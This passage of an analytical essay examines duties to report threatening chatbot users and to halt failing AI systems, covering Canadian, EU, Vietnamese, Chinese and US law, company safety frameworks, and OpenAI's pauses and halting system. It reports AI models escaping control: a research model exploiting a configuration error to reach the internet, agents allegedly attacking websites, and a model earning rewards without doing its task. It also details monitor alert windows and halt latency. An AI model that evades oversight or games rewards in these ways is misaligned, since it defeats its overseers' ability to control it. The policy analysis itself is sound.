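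Laidlaw did not oppose all reporting requirements, and she wanted the police to hear about cases where a company has real concerns about people's safety, even if the threat is not imminent. But she thought any legal baseline would probably be close to the policy OpenAI said it had. Dropping the imminence requirement would be a larger change than she expected, because companies would have to report someone with a credible plan for next year. Whether that change would have led to a report about Van Rootselaar depends on how credible OpenAI's reviewers thought her plans were, which the company has not explained in detail.

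A mistaken report may harm the user. OpenAI argued that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families, for example if the police arrive unannounced. Van Dort adds that a police visit can startle someone and escalate into serious harm. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two Canadian ministers, Owen and Hayes (2026) accept that OpenAI's worry is not entirely unreasonable, but they object to the company deciding by itself how much weight to give it.

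The lack of outside review is a stronger complaint against OpenAI than a failure to think about the case. A dozen people read the messages, and some argued for a referral. Trustees who hold a power have a duty to consider using it. If OpenAI had had the same duty about reporting, it could have said that it met it. But trustees also have to answer to a court for decisions they make on improper grounds. In June 2025, nobody outside OpenAI could examine its grounds, or even knew that it had made a decision.

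### Who should decide?

Van Dort proposes to take most of the decision away from companies. They would have to send a tipline, like the one for child abuse, any content that their algorithms flag as a serious threat, and an organisation of experts would advise on whether to involve the police. She thinks this would relieve companies of difficult judgments and spare some users a needless police visit. However, people outside the company would read more private conversations, including many that an employee would have dismissed at a glance. Van Dort concedes that a reporting law may not settle hard cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether there was a credible threat of imminent harm.

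A more modest version would have the company flag worrying conversations and outsiders review them. Giansante reports that Altman and Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether they should go to the police. The experts would have far fewer cases to review, but they would not see threats that the company's software or staff had missed.

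Owen and Hayes oppose starting with a duty to report. They argue that compulsory reporting would make companies monitor private conversations on a scale that is hard to reconcile with Canada's constitutional rights. They also object that it relies on a last resort, when safer design might have prevented the danger from developing. They prefer a regulator that can see each company's thresholds and judge whether they are adequate.

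The Canadian government largely took this approach in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which it introduced on 10 June 2026. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct her to a crisis service. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that the crisis service must connect her with a human who is immediately available. Operators that break the law could face penalties of up to the greater of $10 million or 3% of their worldwide revenue, and higher fines for the most serious offences.

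The bill does not require anyone to tell the police. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, criticised this omission the day after the bill appeared, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The federal culture minister, Marc Miller, had told her that the government wanted guidelines on reporting instead. According to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, the new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police.

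Companies would also have to give the Commission a safety plan that sets out their criteria, if they have any, for referring dangerous users to the police. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece that attacks the bill on privacy grounds, points out the words "if they have any". This condition seems to let a company comply by disclosing that it has no criteria. In that respect the bill requires less than a trustee's duty to consider using a power, though a company might adopt criteria to avoid the embarrassment of admitting it has none.

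It is also unclear how much the crisis provision would have helped at Tumbler Ridge. It applies only if a user expresses an intention, and someone who presents an attack as fiction may not appear to have one. Even then, the service only has to refer the user to help, which the user can refuse.

Parliament may still change the bill. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide whether to add a duty to report.

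### Referrals in 2026 and the prosecutors' demands

Companies sometimes report users without a legal duty. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic told the police about a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who had allegedly told its chatbot, Claude, that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a process much like OpenAI's. Software flagged the conversation, and the company treated the threat as credible after an employee read it. So a person made the judgment, and the AI model did not contact the police itself. Officers arrested the woman, and she faces a felony charge of making a written threat of violence.

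Her alleged threat had a specific target, which makes a referral easier to justify than in the scenarios that OpenAI's reviewers reportedly saw. But the local sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a diary, apparently without realising that Anthropic's employees could read it. People who write violent thoughts in a paper diary don't usually expect the police to respond. The arrest doesn't show that the referral prevented an attack, because the charge is for making the threat and nobody knows whether she would have carried it out.

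On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors from the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asking them to do more. They complained that many AI platforms fail to alert the police to significant risks, and noted that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to tell the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others.

The prosecutors want human reviewers to check high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. Referral to a crisis team partly addresses the worry about armed officers arriving at the home of someone who is ill, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger. The prosecutors also want chatbots to refuse information that would help someone commit gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun. If a user mentions an interest in firearms and shows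 violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should switch to a crisis response that the user can't undo by calling the conversation role play. The prosecutors also asked companies to publish their firearms policies in one place and to audit the safeguards for as long as a service runs.

These are requests. Prosecutors can charge people under existing criminal law, but they have no legal power to create a reporting duty by letter, and the companies may decline even the meetings the prosecutors requested.

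## Must developers and deployers stop a failing AI system?

The prosecutors were worried about people who use chatbots to plan violence. When the AI system itself does the harm, the companies behind it look less like bystanders, because the developer built the system and the deployer put it to use. They are closer to the Indiana department store, which had to rescue the boy whose fingers were caught in its escalator, than to a shopper standing next to the stop button. This makes a duty to stop the system much easier to defend, but few laws state one explicitly, and the European Union has just postponed some of the clearest.

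### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

In 2016 a security robot patrolling a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and continued its patrol once the path was clear. Perez, who reconstructed the accident at Davis station, counts this as an incident in which nobody stopped the system, although the mall took its robots off patrol within days. It is one of 1,400 incidents he analysed from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He excluded 187 because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

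| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but legal authority was missing | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |

In 972 incidents, about 80%, the system kept running or the harm ran its course. When a system did stop, the most common reason was a private decision by a company, which accounted for 76 stops. For example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 within a day of its first racist posts. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32 stops.

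In the 340 cases most like Davis station, someone could have halted the system by pressing a switch or using a legal power, but nobody did. The coding did not cover whether that person had a duty to act, so 340 is not a count of breaches of duty.

"Legal authority" covers several things in the 506 cases. One of Perez's examples is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending when deciding bail and sentences. Courts kept using it for years after researchers had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Its developer was presumably always free to withdraw it, but no one had a duty to withdraw it or the power to make others do so. A case can therefore be counted as lacking legal authority even when the company was able and permitted to stop its system.

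Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. Each classified every incident under the same fixed instructions without seeing the other's answers. Among the retained incidents, they agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on feasibility scores 0.32, which is low. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules he had set beforehand, and decided the cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems himself. He also rechecked 24 hard cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the shared answer in five.

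The split between missing law and missing technology is less certain than the finding that stops are rare. It has no agreement figure, and it depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Under the coding rules, deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms counted as a legal gap, on the grounds that they mainly lacked a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. But according to the same rules, platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who thinks that is the main obstacle would classify many of these cases as technical gaps instead.

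Law was the missing element in only 20% of physical harm cases, compared with 92% of economic harm cases. For systems that act over many steps with little supervision, the figure was 14%, though that is only five of 35 cases. A law that requires companies to stop their AI agents will achieve little if nobody has built a reliable way to stop them.

The database can't show how often companies stop AI systems in general, because it collects cases where something went wrong. If an engineer shuts down a faulty system before it hurts anyone, there may be nothing to report. What should count as a stop is also sometimes unclear. Perez excludes withdrawals that come after the harm is complete, so he counts the mall robot as unstopped. Yet he counts Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests as a stop, though it came after one of the cars had killed a pedestrian. Uber's other cars were arguably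 still a danger, but the other robots were too.

### Building a stop, maintaining it and using it

A duty to stop a failing system can mean a duty to build the means of stopping it, to keep those means working, or to use them when something goes wrong. The law can impose any of these duties without the others. At Davis station, for example, it required a marked stop button, but that requirement did not oblige riders to press it.

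A company that has no way to stop its AI system can argue that it had no duty to do the impossible. That defence answers the charge of failing to stop the system, but not that of failing to build a stop mechanism, just as von Wright's soldier could still be punished for never having learnt to swim. A legislature that only requires companies to use a stop mechanism if they have one therefore rewards those that never build one.

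A developer's duty to build a way to stop the system is less clear when the system is an AI agent, a model connected to a program that lets it act through other software. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent starts ordering thousands of the wrong product. The retailer can cut its access to the ordering system, but the program may try to place orders another way. The company that runs the model can stop it from answering, but the program may keep carrying out instructions it has already received. Neither step cancels an order that a supplier has accepted. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt such a system, from the model down to the power supply, and different firms usually control them. No law or framework he examined requires stopping the system at several of them at once.

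In this example, the retailer and the model company can each do only part of what is needed to stop the agent. Each could reasonably have a duty to do its part and to arrange in advance how to reach the other. If each waits for the other to act first, they are behaving like the passengers at Davis.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on building a stop mechanism into an AI system and on using that mechanism. They apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, so they do not cover most ordinary chatbots. The Act calls the developer a "provider", which also covers a company that commissions a system and sells it under its own name.

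| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Developer | A system that the people overseeing it can interrupt, so that it halts "in a safe state" | Before the system goes on the market |
| 20 | Developer | Immediate action to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate | When the developer has reason to think that the system does not comply with the Act |
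| 26(5) | Deployer | Suspending use, and telling the developer or distributor and the authorities | When the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create an unacceptable risk |

Article 14 requires developers to build in a means of interrupting the system, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't specify when anyone must use it, and as Perez points out, the Act never defines a safe state. The duties of the people assigned to watch the system are a separate question.

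Article 20 partly imposes a duty to stop a failing system, but the developer can repair the system instead of withdrawing it if the repair is enough to make it comply. The duty also applies only when a system does not comply with the Act. A system can meet every requirement and still hurt people, and article 20 does not by itself require the developer to withdraw such a system, although a public authority can demand measures to remove the risk.

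No article of the Act explicitly requires a stop function to keep working, but several provisions together imply a duty to maintain it. Article 72 requires developers to monitor whether their systems continue to comply after sale. If a software update breaks the stop function, the system no longer complies with article 14, and article 20 then requires the developer to act. Because monitoring is required, a developer can't avoid this duty by not looking for problems, as a company can under the American law on child abuse material.

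Article 26(5) imposes the most direct duty to stop, and it falls on the deployer. Once the condition is met, the words "shall suspend" leave the deployer little discretion about what to do. The deployer first judges whether the condition is met, but an authority can later reject that judgment, because the test is whether the deployer had *reason* to think there was a risk.

Article 26(5) could produce a bad result if applied to an ambulance service, because it has no express exception for cases where suspending a system would itself cost lives. Systems that dispatch emergency crews are on the Act's high-risk list. On the earlier model, an engineer had to leave a faulty dispatch system running when the fault would kill two people and a shutdown would kill one. The best way to avoid the problem is through the definition of risk, which refers to danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable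 given the product's purpose. A court could hold that a faulty dispatch system is still acceptable as long as the only alternative is worse. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 addressed the problem explicitly by requiring developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but a regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July that year, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The first group includes hiring software, and the second covers AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates. Systems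 on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. Until the rules apply, a European deployer that keeps a dangerous system running is not breaching article 26(5), though it may be breaking some other law.

### Paying for software that nobody fixed

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) takes effect sooner, on 9 December 2026, but does not cover products already on the market by then. It requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It counts software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

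The older rules, from 1985, suited products that left the factory for good. A manufacturer had a defence if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Many software companies, though, go on changing their products for years after selling them. The Directive handles this roughly as follows:

1. A manufacturer can still use the defence that the defect appeared later.
2. It loses the defence if the defect comes from software, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as this was within its control.
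3. A manufacturer has control if it is able to supply updates, either itself or through someone else.
4. So a manufacturer that could have fixed a dangerous defect may have to pay for the injury, even if the product was safe when it was sold.

The Directive's preamble states that it does not impose any obligation to provide updates, although its rule looks like the inference from "can" to "ought" that Ruggie refused to make about companies' influence. Nobody can use the Directive to make a developer fix a product before an accident. After an accident, an injured person can claim compensation, and the developer cannot defend itself by saying that the product was sound when it was released. The developer can still use that defence if it supplied an update that the owner never installed, because the failure was then outside its control.

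In Hohfeld's terms, the Directive gives the user a claim-right to compensation if she is injured by a defect that an update would have removed, but no claim-right to the update itself. This is almost the reverse of *Tindall*, where the police had a duty to act but owed the victim's widow no damages. A developer that expects to pay for injuries still has a strong reason to issue the update. Its liability depends on having made and sold the product as well as on being able to update it, so a stranger who knew how to patch the software would owe nothing.

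The Directive mentions updates but not shutdowns, though this may not matter much, since a developer can often disable a dangerous feature with an update. Its limits on who can claim, and for what, matter more. It allows claims for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data. Someone humiliated by a deepfake or wrongly rejected by a hiring system would usually get nothing. Much of the harm in Perez's 506 cases was informational, economic or societal in this way, so the Directive helps least with the kinds of harm for which he most often found legal authority missing.

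Other EU laws do require updates in some circumstances. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, will require manufacturers to deal with security flaws for as long as they support a product.

### Vietnam, China and the American chatbot laws

Vietnam already imposes a duty that the EU has postponed. Under article 12 of its Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with technical measures to rectify, suspend or recall the system, and must notify the authorities. Perez considers this the most complete national allocation of responsibility for stopping AI. Like article 20 of the EU Act, article 12 lets the company repair the system instead of suspending it. A company that foresees a serious incident has no duty under article 12 until the incident happens. For systems already running when the law took effect, companies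 have at least a year to comply.

Chinese law requires companies to stop illegal outputs and, in some cases, to limit or stop the service itself. Since 2023, providers of generative AI that discover illegal content have had to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for example by further training the model. Because the law defines what is illegal, this duty serves censorship as well as safety. Under rules for human-like chatbots that took effect in July 2026, a provider that discovers a major security threat must choose between limiting the service's functions and stopping the service, and must keep the records.

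American legislatures have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. Twelve states passed thirteen statutes on them in eighteen months. Each statute requires the operator to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and to have a protocol for referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. In Georgia, Connecticut and Washington, operators also must not try to talk such a user out of taking a break. But all thirteen statutes let the chatbot give out a helpline number and continue talking, because they don't oblige the operator to cut the conversation off.

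There is a case for letting the chatbot keep replying. A desperate user may be worse off if the only thing she is talking to stops responding, and users who expect to be cut off may learn not to mention suicide. But the conversation may also be harming her. California's proposed PAUSE Act, which did not become law, tried to address both concerns. After a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the messages, and could not have described the pause to the user as a punishment. Canada's Bill C-34 would require an interruption at the first such expression.

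The closest American AI law comes to a mandatory stop is a rule about labelling. California's AI Transparency Act requires some developers to build in a hidden disclosure that content came from AI. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability from its system, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. California has no equivalent requirement for a chatbot that encourages someone to hurt himself. A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. Two members of the House of Representatives introduced it in July 2026, but Congress has not passed it.

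### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have promised

Without such laws, the largest developers have written frameworks that describe what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. These frameworks are mostly promises about whether to build or release a model.

| Company | Framework | Commitment to hold back | Commitment to stop a model already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | To delay development and deployment "as needed", in two of three scenarios about its competitors | None |
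| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | To withhold deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable | None |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | To withhold deployment at a "High" level of capability, and halt development at a "Critical" one, until there are adequate safeguards | None |

The last column follows Perez's reading. It means only that these companies haven't committed in these documents to stopping a dangerous model. They might still stop one, and they have withdrawn models before.

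Each company also decides for itself whether the condition in its promise is met. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a board committee oversees those decisions.

Anthropic's promise depends on what other companies are doing. A developer may reasonably think a pause is pointless if a rival will build the same thing a month later. That argument is much weaker when the developer's own model is at fault. If the model is breaking into other people's computers, stopping it protects those people whatever rivals do. Singer's reply about the pond applies here, because other people's failure to help doesn't make a rescue less useful.

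Even a promise to halt can be open to interpretation. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and continued the rest in isolation. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and *Path to Astra* described the stronger safeguards this required. On a natural reading of "halt further development", work should stop until the safeguards exist. On OpenAI's apparent reading, work can continue wherever the safeguards are already in place. Both readings are defensible, and OpenAI itself chose which one to follow.

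### OpenAI's pauses and its halting system

The break-in at Hugging Face in July led OpenAI to set itself much more specific rules. In August, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also described a new monitoring procedure, in which software alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is a false alarm.

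This comes much closer to a duty than anything in the frameworks. The staff have to stop the model unless they can establish within half an hour that it isn't dangerous, so they have to stop it even if they are still disagreeing when the time runs out. "Expected to" is a little softer than "must", though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedure as requiring an immediate pause.

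On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises the account OpenAI gave in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's system now automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work if a frontier research model reaches the internet. OpenAI also held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

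OpenAI has built a central system, called Control Room, for halting models used in its research. Before a model produces more output for a job, the software running it checks whether the job still has permission to continue. When a person or a monitoring system orders a halt, Control Room withdraws the permission and the job's next request fails. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that this takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. The models also stop if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. This design is a good way to enforce a duty to keep a halting system working, because a company that neglects the system loses the use of its models.

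The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to halt. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up a problem, and the teams then had another 30 minutes. A model whose case went to the teams could therefore keep working for about an hour before anyone had to stop it, and a faster halt would barely shorten that time. Control Room cuts off a model's output but doesn't undo what the model has already done. It covers research, and OpenAI says it has other ways to take down its public services.

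A way to stop an AI system is no use if nobody uses it after an alert. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that one of OpenAI's reasons for changing its procedures was an alert that had failed to produce the expected stop.

Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of that month it disclosed two earlier interruptions of its own, which it had not announced at the time. In February it had undone part of a model's training after finding that the model was earning rewards without doing the intended task, and in April it had frozen some of its training environments. Companies do stop work without a legal duty to, but outsiders learn of it when the company chooses to tell them, and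 they cannot count the times it chose not to.

A company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to start again. A forum post, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, argues that the published frameworks don't specify what must be true before work resumes. They typically refer to reducing the risk to an acceptable level without defining that level. One proposal it discusses, by Alaga and Schuett, would set a higher bar for resuming than for pausing, so that a company couldn't restart as soon as the risk fell just below the threshold for pausing. But that proposal doesn't define adequate safeguards for each dangerous capability either.

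### When a company's promise becomes binding

California has given some of these promises legal force. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not itself require a developer to stop a failing system, but a developer that promises in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions, and then doesn't, would be breaking the law. The developer can drop that promise by revising its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons.

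This gives companies a reason to be careful about where they put their promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It kept the Preparedness Framework as its main internal policy, which includes "practices that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). The promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, so unless the newer document repeats it, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 does not make the promise enforceable.

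Companies that sign the EU code, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have, commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. But the signatory decides what is acceptable, as with the companies' own frameworks. Signing is also voluntary, although regulators must take a company's commitments into account when they set fines under the AI Act.

A lawsuit may test another way that safety promises could bind a company. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The complaint also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to ABC 10 News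 San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). If the deception claim succeeds, a developer that advertises safeguards it doesn't have could be liable for the statement, even where no law required the safeguards.

The rest of the case doesn't depend on promises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the complaint as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). This accuses OpenAI of creating a danger, not just failing to remove one, which would make it harder for OpenAI to defend itself by arguing that its frameworks let it decide whether to stop.

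## Must a regulator that can halt an AI system do so?

California's lawsuit concerns harm that has already happened. A regulator with the power to order a halt can act while a system is still running, even if the company doesn't agree that the system is dangerous. But the law rarely requires anyone to stop an AI system. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

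### "Shall" and "may"

The EU AI Act treats its two main enforcers differently. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, "shall" act once they have made certain findings. The European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, "may" act.

| Provision | Who can act | When | What they must or may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 79 | National authorities | A risky AI system breaks the Act's rules | "shall without undue delay require" correction, withdrawal or recall |
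| EU AI Act, article 82 | National authorities | A high-risk system obeys the rules but still endangers people or their rights | "shall require" measures to remove the risk |
| EU AI Act, article 93 | The Commission | Where "necessary and appropriate" | "may request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, article 60 | Heads of central government agencies | People's lives or health are in urgent danger | "may request" an emergency shutdown |
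| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, article 12 | The competent state authorities | After a serious incident, when necessary | May demand suspension, withdrawal or reassessment |
| EU Seveso Directive, article 19 | Member states | A chemical plant's precautions against major accidents are "seriously deficient" | "shall prohibit" its use |

Article 79 works in stages:

1. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk, it must evaluate the system.
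2. If it finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority must itself restrict the system, ban it or take it off the market.

Each stage is mandatory, but the authority has to judge whether its reasons are sufficient and which measure is appropriate. The authority is much like Baden's trustees, who had to distribute the fund's income but could choose who got it. Article 79 therefore imposes a duty to deal with the system, which becomes a duty to halt it only if nothing milder would work.

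Article 82 covers what article 20 leaves out of the developer's own duties. Both articles will have limited effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

The Seveso Directive, named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976, imposes a duty to intervene and grants a power to do so in the same article. Member states must ban the use of a plant with seriously deficient precautions, but they "may" ban the use of one whose operator has failed to submit the required reports on time. The drafters evidently considered which failures should leave officials a choice. The duty depends on the state of the precautions, so an inspector doesn't have to wait for an accident or predict when one will happen.

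A regulator's "request" can have legal force. In Korea, a company that receives a request for an emergency shutdown must comply unless it has a good reason not to. A developer that ignores the Commission's request under article 93 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In both cases the regulator has the legal power to make the request but no express duty to do so.

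One reason to let the Commission choose the remedy is that thousands of products may run on one general-purpose model, and withdrawing it would disable harmless products along with dangerous ones. But that doesn't explain why the Commission should be free to do nothing after finding a serious risk. Article 79 already requires national authorities to act while letting them choose how.

### What can an affected person do?

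Suppose that, once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and the system keeps ranking women with heart attacks too low. Article 85 of the Act allows anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act's rules to complain to the national authority, and one of these women does. The authority must take her complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle her to a decision or set a deadline for one.

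The patient could next go to a national court, where her chances would depend on how far the authority had got in evaluating the triage system. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled on the case of Dieter Janecek, who lived on Munich's ring road, where particle pollution kept exceeding the legal limit. A directive said that member states "shall" draw up action plans for such areas, and Munich had none. The Court held that people directly affected must be able to have a court order a plan, although the authorities kept some discretion over its contents. By the same reasoning, if the authority has found that the system breaks the rules, the patient has a good argument that a court must make the authority take one of the measures in article 79. If the system has never been evaluated, she must first show that the authority had sufficient reason to evaluate it.

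She would find it much harder to get compensation from the authority. A Paris resident sought €21 million from the French state for damage to his health from polluted air, but in 2022 the Court held that the EU's air quality limits did not give individuals a right to damages from the state. As in *Tindall*, the authorities could breach a duty without owing compensation to the people the duty was meant to protect.

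Powers without a "shall" are harder still to enforce. In a case from the German state of Hesse, a savings bank employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without authorisation. The bank disciplined her, and the data protection authority took no further action, though the customer wanted it to fine the bank. The Court ruled in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach of data protection law need not use its corrective powers if that isn't appropriate, necessary or proportionate, for example because the company has already dealt with the problem. The authority must still consider the matter carefully, and a court can check whether it stayed within the limits of its discretion. English law places similar requirements on ministers and trustees.

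If the Commission doesn't act, the remedy is an action for failure to act under article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The applicant must first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission hasn't defined its position within two months, the applicant has two more months to bring a case in the EU's courts.

Suing a regulator for failing to act works when its duty is definite, but works badly when it has discretion. EU law gave the European Commission until 13 December 2013 to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the General Court held in 2015 that the Commission had breached its duty. In *Star Fruit* (1989), a Belgian banana trader wanted the Commission to take France to court over its rules on banana imports. The European Court of Justice rejected the trader's case because the Commission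 could choose whether to bring such proceedings, so nobody could require it to.

A complaint that the Commission had not used article 93 would meet the same obstacle, because of the word "may". In addition, a private person can complain only about a failure to adopt a measure that would be addressed to her or affect her directly and individually, and a request under article 93 is addressed to the developer. The Commission can also end the case by replying that it has decided not to act. She could try to challenge that refusal in a different kind of action, but she would again have to show that the decision concerned her closely enough.

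A company can challenge a ban more easily than its neighbours can challenge a regulator's failure to impose one. The Seveso Directive expressly requires member states to let the operator appeal, but gives neighbours no matching right.

### Acting too late and acting too broadly

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Another MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. China grounded its airlines' MAX aircraft on 11 March, and the European Union's aviation regulator followed on 12 March. The same day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

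No MAX crashed during those two days, so the FAA's hesitation probably caused no deaths. The harmful delay came earlier, after the Indonesian crash, when the FAA told pilots how to respond if the plane's automatic controls wrongly pushed its nose down, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Investigators later found that the same automatic function had contributed to both accidents.

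Under the US statute on aviation emergencies, the FAA's head "may" issue orders at once if he is "of the opinion" that a safety emergency requires immediate action. Replacing "may" with "shall" would not have changed anything on 12 March, because the FAA did not yet think that the evidence justified a grounding. A duty that depends on the regulator's opinion does not help when the regulator forms that opinion too late. A better rule for such cases would shift the burden of proof, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts does. Under a similar rule, an aviation regulator would have had to ground the MAX after the second crash unless it could show that the two accidents were unrelated.

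Such a rule leads to more unnecessary halts, and halts can be very expensive. The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for about 20 months, and by January 2020 Boeing estimated its own costs at more than $18 billion. The grounding was worth the cost because the aircraft had a dangerous fault, but a regulator has to decide before it knows whether a fault exists.

A halt can also cover too much. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started an enormous spill. In late May the US Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work at 33 wells. Companies that supplied the rigs sued. On 22 June a federal judge, Martin Feldman, temporarily blocked the moratorium because the government had not explained why one rig's failure meant that all the others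 were dangerous, or why it had chosen 500 feet.

Regulators grounded every 737 MAX after two had crashed, which was reasonable because the planes shared a design and, quite possibly, a fault. The drilling moratorium covered rigs with different owners, equipment and safety records. In July, Salazar replaced it with a suspension based on the type of drilling equipment instead of water depth, which he lifted in October. His critics had some good points, but a similar blowout could have happened on another rig while he was finding out which ones were safe.

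A regulator that halts AI systems will also have to decide how many to halt. Developers use similar training methods, so if one company's agent escapes its owner's control, other companies' agents may have the same weakness, but they may not. A duty to halt "dangerous systems" would not help the regulator decide.

### The June 2026 directive

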